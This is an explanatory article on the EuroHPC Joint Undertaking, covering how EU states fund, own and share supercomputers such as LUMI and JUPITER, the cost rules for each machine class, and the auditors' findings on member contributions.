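# The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking as a model for sharing computing power among states

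## What EuroHPC is and why European states created it

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU, or EuroHPC) is a public body through which the European Union, its member states and some countries outside the EU buy supercomputers together and share their use. It is based in Luxembourg and began work in November 2018. By June 2026 it had procured twelve machines, according to EuroHPC JU's *Two New EuroHPC Systems Join the TOP500* (2026). Eleven are in operation, including LUMI in Finland and JUPITER in Germany. The twelfth, Alice Recoque in France, should arrive in 2027. EuroHPC also funds research into European processors and software, and since 2024 the EU has given it a growing role in building computing sites for artificial intelligence.

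### Supercomputers and how their users share them

A supercomputer is a very large number of processors connected so they can work on one problem at the same time. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation* (2018), from which EuroHPC grew, describes hundreds of thousands or millions of computing units working in parallel. JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia "superchips", each of which joins a general-purpose processor to a graphics processor (GPU). A GPU does many simple calculations at once, which suits both physical simulation and training AI models. A fast internal network and a large shared data store link the chips. LUMI weighs nearly 150 metric tons, according to EuroHPC JU, and the data centre around MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona has a power capacity of 20 megawatts.

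Engineers measure a supercomputer's speed in floating-point operations per second, or flops, meaning additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. A petaflop is 10^15 of these operations per second and an exaflop is 10^18. A machine that reaches an exaflop is called exascale. The TOP500 list, published twice a year, ranks the 500 fastest supercomputers by their speed on LINPACK, a benchmark that involves solving a huge set of linear equations. The list covers only machines whose owners submit a result, and speed on linear equations is at best a rough guide to how fast a machine will run a climate model.

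Users almost always share a supercomputer. The machine consists of hundreds or thousands of nodes, each roughly a powerful server. A research team applies for a budget of node-hours, where one node-hour is the use of one node for one hour. The team then submits its programs as jobs and specifies what each job needs, such as 200 nodes for six hours. Scheduling software queues the jobs, starts each one when enough nodes are free, and deducts the node-hours, 1,200 in this example, from the team's budget. Many jobs run at the same time, and over a few years the machine serves many users. LUMI had supported more than 4,600 projects by June 2026, according to LUMI (2026).

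This bookkeeping makes a supercomputer fairly easy to own jointly. A machine with 1,000 nodes has 8.76 million node-hours in a year (1,000 × 24 × 365), or somewhat fewer after maintenance. A state entitled to a tenth of them can give its own researchers up to 876,000, and the owners don't have to divide up the hardware. The Commission based its 2018 proposal on this idea. Each contributor would receive computing time in proportion to what it had paid.

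A government that wants a leading supercomputer must pay for the machine, a building with powerful cooling, and electricity for as long as the machine runs. To keep its position, it must buy a new one a few years later, because supercomputers age fast. EuroHPC's LUMI ranked third in the world in June 2022 and eleventh in June 2026, even though its measured speed had risen from about 152 to 380 petaflops as the rest of the machine came into service. Karolina, a smaller EuroHPC machine in Czechia, ranked 69th in 2021 and ranks 266th now. The biggest machines are worth their cost for problems that need thousands of nodes at once, and a small state may have only a handful of research groups with such problems. By pooling funds with other states, it can buy a share of a large machine instead of the whole of a small one.

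### The Commission's argument in 2018

EuroHPC began politically on 23 March 2017, when France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain signed a declaration on supercomputing in Rome. Belgium, Slovenia, Bulgaria, Switzerland, Greece and Croatia signed later. The thirteen countries agreed to work with the Commission, the EU's executive, towards a shared exascale infrastructure by 2022 or 2023.

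In January 2018 the Commission gave its reasons for creating EuroHPC. It wrote that the EU did not have the world's best supercomputers and that those it had could not meet demand. European scientists and companies were seeking computing time outside the EU, which raised questions about who controlled the data they sent there, including health records and trade secrets. National governments and the EU were each funding supercomputing with little coordination. The Commission estimated Europe's spending shortfall relative to the United States, China and Japan at EUR 500 to 750 million a year.

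Industrial policy was also part of the argument. The EU had paid for research into supercomputing technology, but European buyers were not turning the results into machines, so the Commission wanted a joint purchaser that would give European suppliers a first large customer. Progress on this goal has been slower. JUPITER's general-purpose module uses a European processor, SiPearl's Rhea1, but the GPUs in all twelve EuroHPC machines come from Nvidia or AMD, both American companies.

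The Commission's boldest claim was that no member state could, on its own, buy and run exascale machines, develop the surrounding technology, and do both as quickly as the world leaders. That is easier to believe than the claim that Germany or France could not have paid for one large computer, and for small states it is obvious.

The Commission presented its case with more confidence than the evidence supported. It consulted research users, computing centres and suppliers that it thought representative of the field, received almost 100 replies, and reported overwhelming support. Most of those groups stood to use, run or sell the machines, so their support is weak evidence that the money would not have done more good elsewhere. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, gave a positive opinion "with reservations". Not all of the money was new. The Union's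 first contribution, EUR 486 million, came from budgets already committed to supercomputing, and the Commission expected the states to rely largely on investments they had already planned. Much of EuroHPC's early work was coordinating existing spending, and the lack of such coordination was one of the complaints it was meant to answer.

### What PRACE had already done

European states were already sharing supercomputers before 2018. The Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe (PRACE), an association of national computing organisations, let researchers from across Europe compete for time on a few of the continent's largest machines, with expert reviewers choosing among the proposals. The machines belonged to the countries or centres that had bought them, so a country that had bought none had no stake in the hardware. PRACE could allocate time only on machines that its richer members had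 decided to build and were willing to share. It owned no machines and had no common budget for buying a bigger one.

The Commission presented EuroHPC as building on PRACE, whose members included the main national investors. The Commission expected to keep relying on PRACE for access and user support, and the later law still allows EuroHPC and PRACE to cooperate on access and training. EuroHPC added the power to buy and own supercomputers.

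### A joint undertaking and its members

A joint undertaking is a body set up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, through which the Union and other members fund a programme together. It has its own legal personality, so EuroHPC itself can sign a contract with a computer manufacturer, own what it buys, employ staff and appear in court. The Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, sets up a joint undertaking by regulation.

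The Commission compared a joint undertaking with two alternatives. It could continue the existing programmes with revisions, or set up a European Research Infrastructure Consortium, an EU legal form for states that want to run a research facility together. It preferred the joint undertaking because a single body could hold the members' financial commitments, buy machines jointly, own them, open them to users without discrimination and run a research programme. A single Governing Board would also replace the four programme committees with which the Commission had been negotiating its supercomputing plans.

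The Commission had ruled out an intergovernmental organisation, the kind states create by treaty, before it began the detailed comparison. It explained in one sentence that the legal basis would evidently not meet the fundamental requirements of a joint European initiative. The Commission was looking for a body that could run Union programmes and spend Union money. It did not examine whether a treaty organisation could buy and share a supercomputer, which matters for a group of allies outside the EU because such an organisation would be one of their obvious options.

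EuroHPC has three kinds of member:

- The Union, which the Commission represents and which pays from the EU budget.
- The Participating States, which are EU member states and some non-EU countries that have joined EU funding programmes by agreement.
- Private associations. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) named two as eligible: ETP4HPC, which brings together companies and research bodies in supercomputing, and DAIRO, an association for data, AI and robotics known until 2020 as the Big Data Value Association.

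EuroHPC is formally a public-private partnership, but only the Union and the states sit on its Governing Board, which takes the main decisions, including all those on procurement. Industry and academia have an advisory board. The Commission wanted this arrangement from the beginning because some of the private members' own companies sell supercomputers and would otherwise have helped choose the winning bid.

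EuroHPC is also temporary. It is set to end on 31 December 2033, six years after the close of the 2021–2027 EU budget period that provides its current EU funding. The Council allowed the extra years so that EuroHPC could see its last research grants through and finish its work on the machines.

### Four legal steps

The Council has rewritten EuroHPC's mandate three times since founding it.

- **2018.** The Council adopted the founding Regulation (EU) 2018/1488 on 28 September. The Commission had proposed two machines somewhat short of exascale and at least two smaller ones, and had left the purchase of exascale machines for later. EuroHPC worked under the Commission's control until September 2020, when it became autonomous.
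- **2021.** Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 replaced the founding regulation on the basis of the new EU budget. It extended the mission to exascale and quantum computers. This is still the law in force, as later amended.
- **2024.** Regulation (EU) 2024/1732 added AI Factories, sites that combine an AI-capable supercomputer with support for researchers and companies.
- **2026.** Regulation (EU) 2026/150 took effect on 20 January. It added AI Gigafactories, which are much larger AI computing sites, and made EuroHPC responsible for the Union's wider programme in quantum technologies, as EuroHPC JU (2026) announced that day.

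The first two steps concerned shared supercomputers for scientific research. The Council used the last two to direct EuroHPC towards AI and company users, within about eighteen months and without founding a new institution.

### The machines

The table lists the twelve supercomputers and their November 2026 ranks, as reported by EuroHPC JU. Where a row has two ranks, each is for a separately measured part of the same machine.

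| Machine | Host country | Class | Year of launch | TOP500 rank, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Germany | High-end (exascale) | 2025 | 5 |
| Alice Recoque | France | High-end (exascale) | 2027, expected | on order |
| LUMI | Finland | Pre-exascale | 2022 | 11 |
| Leonardo | Italy | Pre-exascale | 2022 | 13 |
| MareNostrum 5 | Spain | Pre-exascale | 2023 | 18 and 68 |
| DAEDALUS | Greece | Mid-range | 2026 | 34 |
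| Arrhenius | Sweden | Mid-range | 2026 | 45 |
| MeluXina | Luxembourg | Petascale | 2021 | 190 |
| Karolina | Czechia | Petascale | 2021 | 266 |
| Discoverer | Bulgaria | Petascale | 2021 | 339 |
| Deucalion | Portugal | Petascale | 2023 | 377 |
| Vega | Slovenia | Petascale | 2021 | 389 and 464 |

EuroHPC bought its first eight machines under the 2018 regulation, as pre-exascale or petascale systems. Since 2021 the legal classes have been high-end, for exascale and above, and mid-range, for machines at least a tenth as fast as exascale. The lower limit is not sharp in practice. EuroHPC counts DAEDALUS and Arrhenius as mid-range, although they reach about 86 and 67 petaflops on LINPACK, which is less than a tenth of an exaflop.

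Leonardo's new section, LISA, opened in Bologna in June 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Inauguration of SOL, a New Quantum Computer Together with LISA* (2026). It entered the TOP500 under its own name in November, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). LISA is an upgrade to Leonardo, so it does not count as a thirteenth machine.

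The fleet is a real improvement on the situation that drew complaints in 2018, but it came late. The thirteen signatories wanted exascale computing by 2022 or 2023, and JUPITER did not arrive until 2025. It is now one of five machines in the world above an exaflop on LINPACK. TOP500 (2026) reports that the leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, reaches 2.198 exaflops, about twice JUPITER's speed. It is hard to say how much of this improvement Europe owes to pooling, since some of the states would surely have bought large machines anyway. The case for pooling is stronger lower on the world list, where Bulgaria, Slovenia and Portugal have machines that they bought with Union help.

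## Who pays for a machine and who owns it

The European Union pays a percentage of the cost of a EuroHPC machine. The country that houses the machine, alone or with partner countries, normally pays the rest. The machine's legal class determines both the percentage the Union pays and who owns the machine. The Council of the European Union set these rules in Regulation (EU) 2021/1173.

### The Union's money and its condition

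The Union's part comes from three programmes in the EU budget. Horizon Europe funds research, the Digital Europe Programme funds digital infrastructure and skills, and the Connecting Europe Facility funds cross-border networks. In 2021 the Council of the European Union capped their combined contribution to EuroHPC at EUR 3.08 billion. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) raised the ceiling by about a third, to EUR 4.12 billion.

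| Programme | Main use at EuroHPC under the 2021 text | Ceiling in 2021 (EUR million) | Ceiling from January 2026 (EUR million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe | Research and innovation grants | 900.0 | 1,660.0 |
| Digital Europe | Buying and running machines, training | 1,981.3 | 2,142.3 |
| Connecting Europe Facility | Fast links between sites | 200.0 | 320.0 |
| Total | | 3,081.3 | 4,122.3 |

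Almost three quarters of the increase comes from Horizon Europe, but this money need not all go to research grants. The 2026 amendment deleted the paragraphs that tied each programme to a purpose, and it describes the split between the programmes as indicative.

Both totals include EUR 92 million for administration. The Union pays all of EuroHPC's administrative costs, so states pay no subscription to run its Luxembourg office.

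The Union pays only if the Participating States together contribute at least as much. The law sets no quota for any state. The states agree among themselves how to reach the total, and each decides how much to offer. A state can contribute by paying its share of a machine or by topping up the research grants that EuroHPC awards to applicants on its territory. It can veto the use of its own money for those applicants. Computing time that a state lends to EuroHPC does not count towards the total.

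This matching is loose because the condition applies only to the total, so a government with no interest in hosting or sharing a machine can pay very little and remain a member. A government that does want one still has a reason to help pay for each machine, because it knows its money will attract Union money.

On paper, members face severe penalties for not paying. If a member doesn't pay what it promised, EuroHPC's executive director sets it a deadline. If it misses the deadline, the Governing Board meets to decide whether to expel it or take other measures, and the member cannot vote until it has paid. The other members don't have to make up the difference. If the states or the private members fall short as a group, the Commission can reduce, suspend or end the Union's contribution, or start winding EuroHPC up.

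### EU money that counts as national money

Some of the "national" half can come from the EU budget. Member states receive EU funds for regional development, social policy, fisheries and rural areas. If a state spends some of this money on a EuroHPC machine, the payment legally counts as a national contribution.

Suppose a machine costs EUR 300 million, and the Union and a state each owe half. The Union pays its half directly. The state takes EUR 100 million of its half from its EU regional funds and EUR 50 million from its own treasury, so the EU budget covers EUR 250 million in total. The state's contribution from regional funds is still real, since it could have spent that money on a railway. The computing time that money buys also belongs to the state, because only the Union's direct payment counts towards the Union share.

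The Council's 2021 regulation allowed states to use money from the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's large fund for economic recovery after the pandemic, alongside EuroHPC projects. It did not count that money as a national contribution, although the European Parliament had asked for this. The Council adopted Parliament's position in January 2026 for supercomputers, quantum computers, AI Factories and AI Gigafactories. States had to transfer the money to EuroHPC irrevocably by 31 August 2026.

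The Council of the European Union presented the change as a way to build strategic infrastructure faster. The change also suited any government that was running out of time to use its recovery money, because a transfer to EuroHPC counted as meeting the fund's deadline.

So when the Union and the states split the cost 50–50, national taxpayers have not necessarily raised half the money separately. This helps the poorer members considerably. A group of allies with no common budget could not offer similar help, and its poorer members would need national money or a richer partner willing to pay for them.

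### The rules for each class

The 2021 regulation sets separate cost rules for three classes of supercomputer. The third class, industrial-grade, covers machines that are at least mid-range and have stronger security and confidentiality for company users. The acceptance test in the table checks that a new machine meets its specification.

| Class | Union pays at most | Who pays the rest | Owner | When EuroHPC's ownership can end |
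|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end | 50% of purchase and 50% of running costs | Host country or hosting consortium | EuroHPC | From five years after the acceptance test |
| Mid-range | 35% of purchase and 35% of running costs | Host country or hosting consortium | EuroHPC and the paying state or states, jointly | After full depreciation |
| Industrial-grade | 35% of purchase only | A consortium of private partners | EuroHPC, alone or with the private consortium | From four years after the acceptance test |

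Quantum computers follow the high-end rules, except that EuroHPC can part with them after four years.

The states pay at least half of the cost of a high-end machine but own none of it. In return they get computing time, which is the useful part for a research ministry. EuroHPC's Governing Board decides on any later sale of the machine. With a mid-range machine, EuroHPC owns only the part paid for with Union money.

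In its 2021 opinion, Parliament asked the Union to pay up to 50% of the purchase and running costs of mid-range machines, instead of the 35% the Commission had proposed. It approved the whole package of amendments by 643 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. The Council had to consult Parliament but did not have to follow its opinion, and the final law kept 35%.

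For a machine that costs EUR 60 million to buy and EUR 50 million to run, the states pay at least EUR 71.5 million at the lower Union rate instead of the EUR 55 million they would have paid at the higher one, a difference of EUR 16.5 million. In return they keep 65% of the computing time instead of 50%. A country with many researchers waiting for time might prefer the lower rate, but one that can barely find the money would surely have preferred Parliament's higher rate. The Union's fixed budget would then have bought fewer machines.

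The industrial-grade terms look poor for companies. If the same machine were industrial-grade, the Union would pay up to EUR 21 million, or about 19% of the total cost, and the private partners would pay at least EUR 89 million, including all the running costs. But the Union's share of computing time follows its share of the purchase price, so it could claim up to 35% of the time. None of EuroHPC's twelve supercomputers is industrial-grade.

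### One machine from purchase to transfer

In a hypothetical example, the Union and three states, A, B and C, pay for a high-end machine that will stand in A. It costs EUR 300 million to buy and EUR 40 million a year to run, and EuroHPC keeps it for five years, so the total cost of ownership is EUR 500 million. The Union pays 50%, the most the law allows, and A, B and C split the other half 60:30:10.

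| Payer | Purchase (EUR million) | Running costs per year (EUR million) | Total over five years (EUR million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 150 | 20 | 250 | 50% |
| State A (host) | 90 | 12 | 150 | 30% |
| State B | 45 | 6 | 75 | 15% |
| State C | 15 | 2 | 25 | 5% |
| Total | 300 | 40 | 500 | 100% |

A, B and C must include in their bid a written commitment to pay their half of the machine's cost for as long as EuroHPC owns it. EuroHPC then signs an agreement with the computing centre in A, holds a tender and buys the machine. The states pay EuroHPC their share of the price in cash.

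Running costs are handled differently. The computing centre buys the electricity and employs the technicians. The Union covers up to half of these costs, and the rest counts as an in-kind contribution from the states, meaning that they provide something of value without paying cash into EuroHPC's budget.

If electricity prices rise and the machine costs EUR 60 million a year to run, the total cost over five years increases by EUR 100 million. The Union may pay half of the increase, but the law only sets a maximum for its share and leaves the rest of the total cost to the states. If the Union's payment stays at EUR 250 million, A's bill rises from EUR 150 million to EUR 210 million and C's from EUR 25 million to EUR 35 million. A small state should read the commitment document knowing that the states' costs are open-ended.

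After five years the Governing Board can transfer the machine to the computing centre, sell it to someone else or decommission it. If the centre takes it, it must pay EuroHPC the machine's residual value. The law leaves the method of calculation to the agreement between EuroHPC and the centre. If they agree to write off the price evenly over six years, a machine that cost EUR 300 million has a residual value of EUR 50 million after five.

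It is less clear how much of the EUR 50 million the centre owes. The article on high-end machines refers to the supercomputer's residual value and does not limit the payment to the Union's half, even though A, B and C have already paid for the other half. For industrial-grade machines, the regulation's preamble mentions only the Union's share. A careful host would want its agreement to set the payment at EUR 25 million.

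A centre may not want the machine even at the lower price. A five-year-old supercomputer uses about as much electricity as when it was new, and newer machines do far more work for the same power. If the Board decides to decommission it at a cost of, say, EUR 6 million, EuroHPC and the centre pay EUR 3 million each. After a transfer, EuroHPC pays none of the later costs.

The host of a mid-range machine has less choice, because the law requires EuroHPC to transfer its share of the machine to the computing centre once the machine has fully depreciated. By then there should be little or no residual value to repay, but the centre also becomes responsible for disposing of the machine. Private partners who co-own an industrial-grade machine with EuroHPC pay the whole cost of decommissioning it.

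EuroHPC closes at the end of 2033, when any machine that passed its acceptance test after 2028 will still be less than five years old. The Board can transfer, sell or decommission such a machine early. A machine that passes in 2027, when Alice Recoque should arrive, reaches its fifth year in 2032, before the closure. Any money left after EuroHPC has paid its debts goes back to the members in proportion to their financial contributions.

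### What the members have actually contributed

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, checks EuroHPC's books every year. Its *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025) gives EuroHPC's accounts and payments a clean opinion and compares what each kind of member had contributed by the end of 2024 with the targets for two EU budget periods.

| Member | Target, 2014–2020 programmes (EUR million) | Contributed | Target, 2021–2027 programmes (EUR million) | Contributed |
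|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 536.0 | 477.4 (89%) | 3,151.3 | 915.2 (29%) |
| Participating States | 476.0 | 231.5 (49%) | 2,989.3 | 139.8 (5%) |
| Private members | 420.0 | 20.0 (5%) | 900.0 | 2.8 (0.3%) |
| Total | 1,432.0 | 728.9 (51%) | 7,040.6 | 1,057.8 (15%) |

These totals predate almost all spending on AI Factories, whose first sites EuroHPC chose in December 2024. The Court's report on 2025 appeared on 28 October 2026, according to InfoEUROPA's *Informe anual sobre las agencias de la UE 2025* (2026). The newer Union target is slightly above the 2021 ceiling because the United Kingdom added EUR 91 million, which more than offset a mid-term cut of EUR 21 million. Such a contribution from an associated country does not oblige the states to pay more unless they agree to.

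The states' low figure of 5% is a poor measure of whether they are keeping their promises, because they recognise many of their costs and report them to EuroHPC only when a project has finished. The table also leaves out cash that they paid directly to contractors and grant holders. For the older programmes, the European Court of Auditors found that the states' legal commitments were in line with the target, even though their recorded contributions had reached only 49%. Those contributions were EUR 179.6 million in cash for supercomputers and EUR 51.9 million in running costs.

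The auditors give no such reassurance about commitments for the newer programmes. They say the figures are low partly because EuroHPC moved money from planned investments to AI Factories. The states had also not yet reported any in-kind running costs for this period, which is unsurprising because JUPITER, the first high-end machine, started only in 2025.

The private members' shortfall, by contrast, will not close with time. The European Quantum Industry Consortium has joined the two associations named in the 2021 law, so EuroHPC now has three private members. They contribute almost entirely in kind. If a company spends EUR 2 million on a joint project and receives EUR 1 million in public grants, the other EUR 1 million counts as an in-kind contribution.

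However, the companies can earn this credit in very few projects. The rules exclude private members from the investments that Digital Europe funds, such as buying supercomputers, and these make up about 70% of EuroHPC's activities. That leaves only innovation grants, which the auditors put at about 3% of EuroHPC's Horizon Europe funds. This is EUR 27 million of the 2021 allocation of EUR 900 million. To reach their target, the companies would have to spend more than thirty euros of their own for every euro of grant.

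The auditors have raised this problem every year since their report on 2021. They say that EuroHPC will miss the target unless the target or the financing rules change. The 2026 amendment changed neither, but it created a separate route for private money through the AI Gigafactories, where the Union pays at most 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure.

Some other joint undertakings do much better, partly because they can count more kinds of spending. In the 2014–2020 programmes, the one for hydrogen technology reached 176% of its members' combined target. More than half of its members' contributions came from private activities outside its own work programme, which EuroHPC's private members could not count. These percentages are therefore a poor measure of how keen the companies are. The missing EUR 900 million hardly affects EuroHPC's supercomputers, because no high-end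 or mid-range purchase depends on it. It does mean that, at the end of 2024, EuroHPC was a public-private partnership almost in name only.

The Commission could have used the private shortfall as grounds to cut the Union's contribution, but the Council raised the ceiling by a third. The threat of such a cut is weak because it would mainly hurt the Union's own programme.

### Money that EuroHPC had not spent

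At the end of 2024, EuroHPC held a cash surplus of EUR 904.7 million, up from EUR 840.7 million a year earlier. The 2024 surplus was nearly as much as the Union had contributed under the 2021–2027 programmes. EuroHPC used only 19% of its Digital Europe payment budget in 2024 and 18% in 2023.

The turn towards AI explains part of this. EuroHPC set aside about EUR 653 million from Digital Europe and EUR 112 million from Horizon Europe for the first seven AI Factories, and cancelled or postponed other investments to finance them. It also paid out only 27% of its 2024 budget for grants under Horizon 2020, the research programme before Horizon Europe. EuroHPC told the auditors that it had been slow to check the technical and financial reports that grant holders must submit before being paid. It was also short of staff, with 14 of the 39 posts that the Commission had granted it in 2021 still vacant.

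But the surplus is older than the AI Factories. In a Slovenian summary of the auditors' report on 2023, Darja Kocbek writes that EuroHPC and two other joint undertakings had asked for EU contributions well above their needs. The auditors saw this as a sign of poor cash management that kept money from other EU activities. In these years, EuroHPC had more trouble turning public money into machines and research on time than raising it.

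When EuroHPC buys machines, it also takes on financial risk from its suppliers, some of which it pays in advance. In its 2024 accounts, it warned that one supplier's financial trouble could cost it up to EUR 88.4 million.

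## How LUMI is shared by eleven states and JUPITER is hosted by one

One country can pay the national half of a large EuroHPC machine's cost, or several can split it. Eleven states split that half for LUMI, in Kajaani, Finland. Germany alone pays it for JUPITER, at Jülich near Cologne, with the federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia sharing the cost. EuroHPC chose LUMI's host under the 2018 regulation and JUPITER's under the 2021 one, but the steps came in the same order.

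### How EuroHPC chooses a host

EuroHPC begins with a call for expression of interest, in which it describes the kind of machine it wants and invites computing centres to offer to house it. A centre applies on behalf of its own state or of a hosting consortium, a group of states that will pay together. It must be in an EU member state, so Norway can pay for a machine but cannot house one. Independent experts evaluate the applications, and the Governing Board makes the choice. In the 2021 regulation, the Council of the European Union listed six things the Board must consider:

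- how well the offer fits the specifications in the call;
- the total cost of ownership, with an accurate estimate of the running costs and a way to verify them;
- the centre's experience in installing and running similar systems;
- the quality of its building, its computer systems, its security and its network links to the rest of the EU;
- the quality of service it can promise to users;
- a document proving that the state or states behind it will pay whatever the Union does not.

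The list is open-ended and the regulation assigns no weights to its items, so the Board has wide discretion. The last item is in effect a precondition, since even an excellent centre has nothing to offer without a government willing to pay. The items on experience and infrastructure favour countries that already have a big computing centre. A country without one will usually do better as a partner in another country's machine.

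A state that already hosts a high-end or mid-range machine cannot compete for the next generation of such machines until five years after its previous selection. The Council wanted the machines spread fairly across the Union. EuroHPC selected Jülich in June 2022, so Germany must wait until June 2027. For quantum computers, the wait is two years.

### The hosting agreement

EuroHPC signs a hosting agreement with the winning centre before it looks for a supplier, so it already has a building, an operator and governments that have promised to pay when it starts buying hardware. The centre also influences the choice of machine, because the tender must take account of the specifications and user needs in the centre's application.

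The regulation requires the agreement to settle, among other things:

- what each party may and must do during the purchase, including the acceptance tests;
- the quality of service that users can expect, and who is liable if something goes wrong in operation;
- the conditions of access to the Union share, and the method for counting access time;
- the part of the total cost that the centre must get its state or states to cover;
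- plans for energy efficiency and environmental sustainability;
- the protection of personal data, trade secrets and the machine itself;
- a certified audit procedure for the running costs and for the time each user receives;
- what happens at the end, including how to calculate the machine's residual value.

By 31 January each year, the centre must send the Governing Board an audit report and figures on the previous year's use of access time. The audit matters because the states' share of the running costs counts as their contribution in kind, and the centre reports those costs. A centre with several computers could easily charge too much of its electricity bill to the one the Union helps fund. The regulation's preamble therefore suggests separating a high-end EuroHPC machine from the centre's national systems, physically if possible.

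EU law governs the agreement, and the law of the host country fills any gaps. The agreement must give the Court of Justice of the European Union jurisdiction over everything it covers. The EU treaty calls this an arbitration clause, which is a little misleading because disputes go to the EU's own court, not private arbitrators.

The hosting agreement is between EuroHPC and the computing centre. The states behind the centre make a separate agreement with it. If one of them stopped paying, EuroHPC could apply its penalties for members in default, but its claim under the hosting agreement would be against the centre, which had agreed to arrange the money. The centre would then have to recover the money from the state under their separate agreement. Access to the EU court is guaranteed only for disputes under the hosting agreement, so a consortium needs to decide how its members will settle disputes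 with each other.

### Why the states chose Kajaani

CSC, a Finnish non-profit computing company, runs LUMI. The Finnish state owns 70% of CSC, and the country's higher education institutions own the other 30%. CSC has provided scientific computing since 1971, but LUMI was still a big step, with a budget of just over EUR 202 million, about three times CSC's turnover in 2022.

CSC could offer hydroelectric power and a site that Computer Weekly describes as a former paper mill. LUMI's waste heat goes into the town's heating network. Sigma2, the company that runs Norway's national supercomputers, expected it to cover 20% of the area's yearly heating needs. These advantages appealed to governments that had promised to cut emissions. The Flemish government estimated that a machine of LUMI's size would cause 50,000 tons of CO2 emissions a year if it ran on electricity from fossil fuels.

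According to CSC, the Regional Council of Kainuu, the area around Kajaani, also granted EUR 4.2 million from the EU's regional development fund so that the data centre could house LUMI. This was in addition to LUMI's main budget.

A senior civil servant in the Finnish education ministry gave trust as a further reason, saying that the reliability of CSC and Finland had persuaded the Commission and the partner countries to invest. She was not a neutral judge, but her claim is plausible. The partners were paying in advance for a machine they would not own, in a building they did not control, and most of them had already worked with CSC for years.

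Price was probably at least as important. Eight professors led by the mathematician Annie Cuyt compared EuroHPC's machines for the Flemish academy of sciences. Their report, *HPC-Vlaanderen in het Europese supercomputing ecosysteem* (Cuyt, De Winter and colleagues, 2024), gives LUMI's purchase price as EUR 144.5 million for 386 petaflops, or about EUR 0.37 million per petaflop. EuroHPC's five petascale machines cost between EUR 1.6 million and EUR 2.8 million per petaflop.

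Part of this gap comes from the smaller machines' age and design rather than their size. Most of them came earlier than LUMI, and Bulgaria's has no GPUs, which provide most of LUMI's speed. But a gap of four to seven times is large enough that a small state with programs suited to GPUs would have had good reason to buy a share in LUMI.

### What a state pays and what it gets

The Union provided half of LUMI's budget and the consortium the other half. EuroHPC owns the machine and awards half of the computing time. The states divide the remaining half in proportion to what they paid, according to LUMI's *Resource allocation*. Each state's share of the total computing time is therefore roughly its payment divided by the full budget of EUR 202 million.

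Of the eleven states that share LUMI, Finland pays the most and Belgium the second most. *Introduction to LUMI* (2022), a set of slides for a user session, lists Norway's share as about 2% in January 2022. If that means 2% of the whole machine, it corresponds to a payment of about EUR 4 million and to around seven days a year of the entire computer.

Belgium's federal and regional governments had to agree on funding before the country could join the LUMI consortium. In March 2019 the federal government offered up to EUR 5 million (news.belgium.be, *Ondersteuning van de Belgische deelname aan de gemeenschappelijke onderneming EuroHPC*, 2019), conditional on a formal commitment from the regions. Belgium could not promise anything to its partners until the regions had confirmed their contributions in writing.

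Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, contributed EUR 3.5 million. Its science department, EWI, expected this to at least double the computing capacity available to Flanders for five years, at a much lower cost than a machine of its own (*Een van 's werelds machtigste supercomputers, LUMI, zal het Vlaamse onderzoek*, 2020). The contribution is about 1.7% of LUMI's budget. The same share of LUMI's computing power is about 6.7 petaflops, nearly as much as the whole of Vega in Slovenia, which cost EUR 17.2 million to buy.

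States have to budget even for cheap computing time. Cuyt and colleagues complain that Flanders has funded its contributions to European supercomputing projects case by case, and they ask for permanent funding at every level, including the European one. They use these machines, and Cuyt helped found the Flemish supercomputing centre, so they have an obvious interest in getting that funding. But a partner that has to find new money each time may drop out when the machine needs replacing. EuroHPC JU (2026) names only six of LUMI's eleven states as members of the consortium for its AI-focused successor, LUMI-AI.

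Researchers in an EU country that paid nothing into the LUMI consortium can still apply for time from EuroHPC's half of the machine. Researchers in consortium countries can apply for that time too, and they also have their national share. A government that contributes therefore buys a guaranteed amount of time that it can award by its own rules, including to projects that might lose a Europe-wide competition.

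### Running one machine for eleven owners of time

All LUMI users have access to the whole system in Kajaani, and no state has its own cabinets there. The accounting units are GPU-hours, CPU-hours (for general-purpose processors) and storage-hours. A Norwegian team can therefore use a large part of the machine for an afternoon, which it couldn't do if Norway had received 2% of the hardware instead.

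Bookkeeping for LUMI is more complicated than for a national machine because eleven countries approve projects separately and CSC has to know who may use what. The partners use Puhuri, an online service that sends details of projects, users and their allowances from the national bodies to the computer. The University of Tartu in Estonia operates Puhuri, and a Nordic research-computing programme helped pay for it.

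Each country awards its LUMI time through its own procedure. In Norway, a national committee awards it through the same regular calls as time on Norwegian machines, according to Sigma2. Belgium opened its first call in April 2022. CÉCI, which groups the computing centres of Belgium's French-speaking universities, told researchers they could ask for up to 10 million core-hours (a core-hour is one hour on one processor core). This year the Belgian call had three cut-off dates, in March, June and October, according to LUMI's *Call for resources open for Belgian researchers* (2026).

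The consortium has two committees. Every country has a representative on the Strategic Committee, and most of these representatives come from national computing organisations, universities or research councils. The Operational Management Board is much smaller. The members LUMI lists come from Finland, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Czechia and Estonia, but not from Belgium, which pays the second-largest share.

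CSC's managing director, Kimmo Koski, appears as chair of the Strategic Committee, and CSC's Pekka Lehtovuori as chair of the management board. This is convenient because CSC knows the machine best, but it also means that CSC leads the meetings at which the partners need to oversee its work. The annual audit for EuroHPC is a useful outside check.

LUMI also sets aside some computing time, called the director's share, that can be granted quickly in an emergency such as a pandemic or a threat to national security. Without it, a government with an urgent problem would have to wait for a call for applications or use up its own allowance.

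### How the Netherlands joined late

The consortium has grown twice since CSC signed the hosting agreement in November 2019. It had nine member countries then, according to insideHPC's *EuroHPC sets stage for pre-exascale LUMI supercomputer at CSC in Finland* (2019). Iceland had joined by October 2020, when SiliconANGLE's *HPE lands $160M+ deal to build 550-petaflop research supercomputer* (2020) listed ten. The Netherlands became the eleventh when the machine was already in full operation. The Strategic Committee approved the country's entry, according to LUMI's announcement, and Dutch researchers gained access in 2024.

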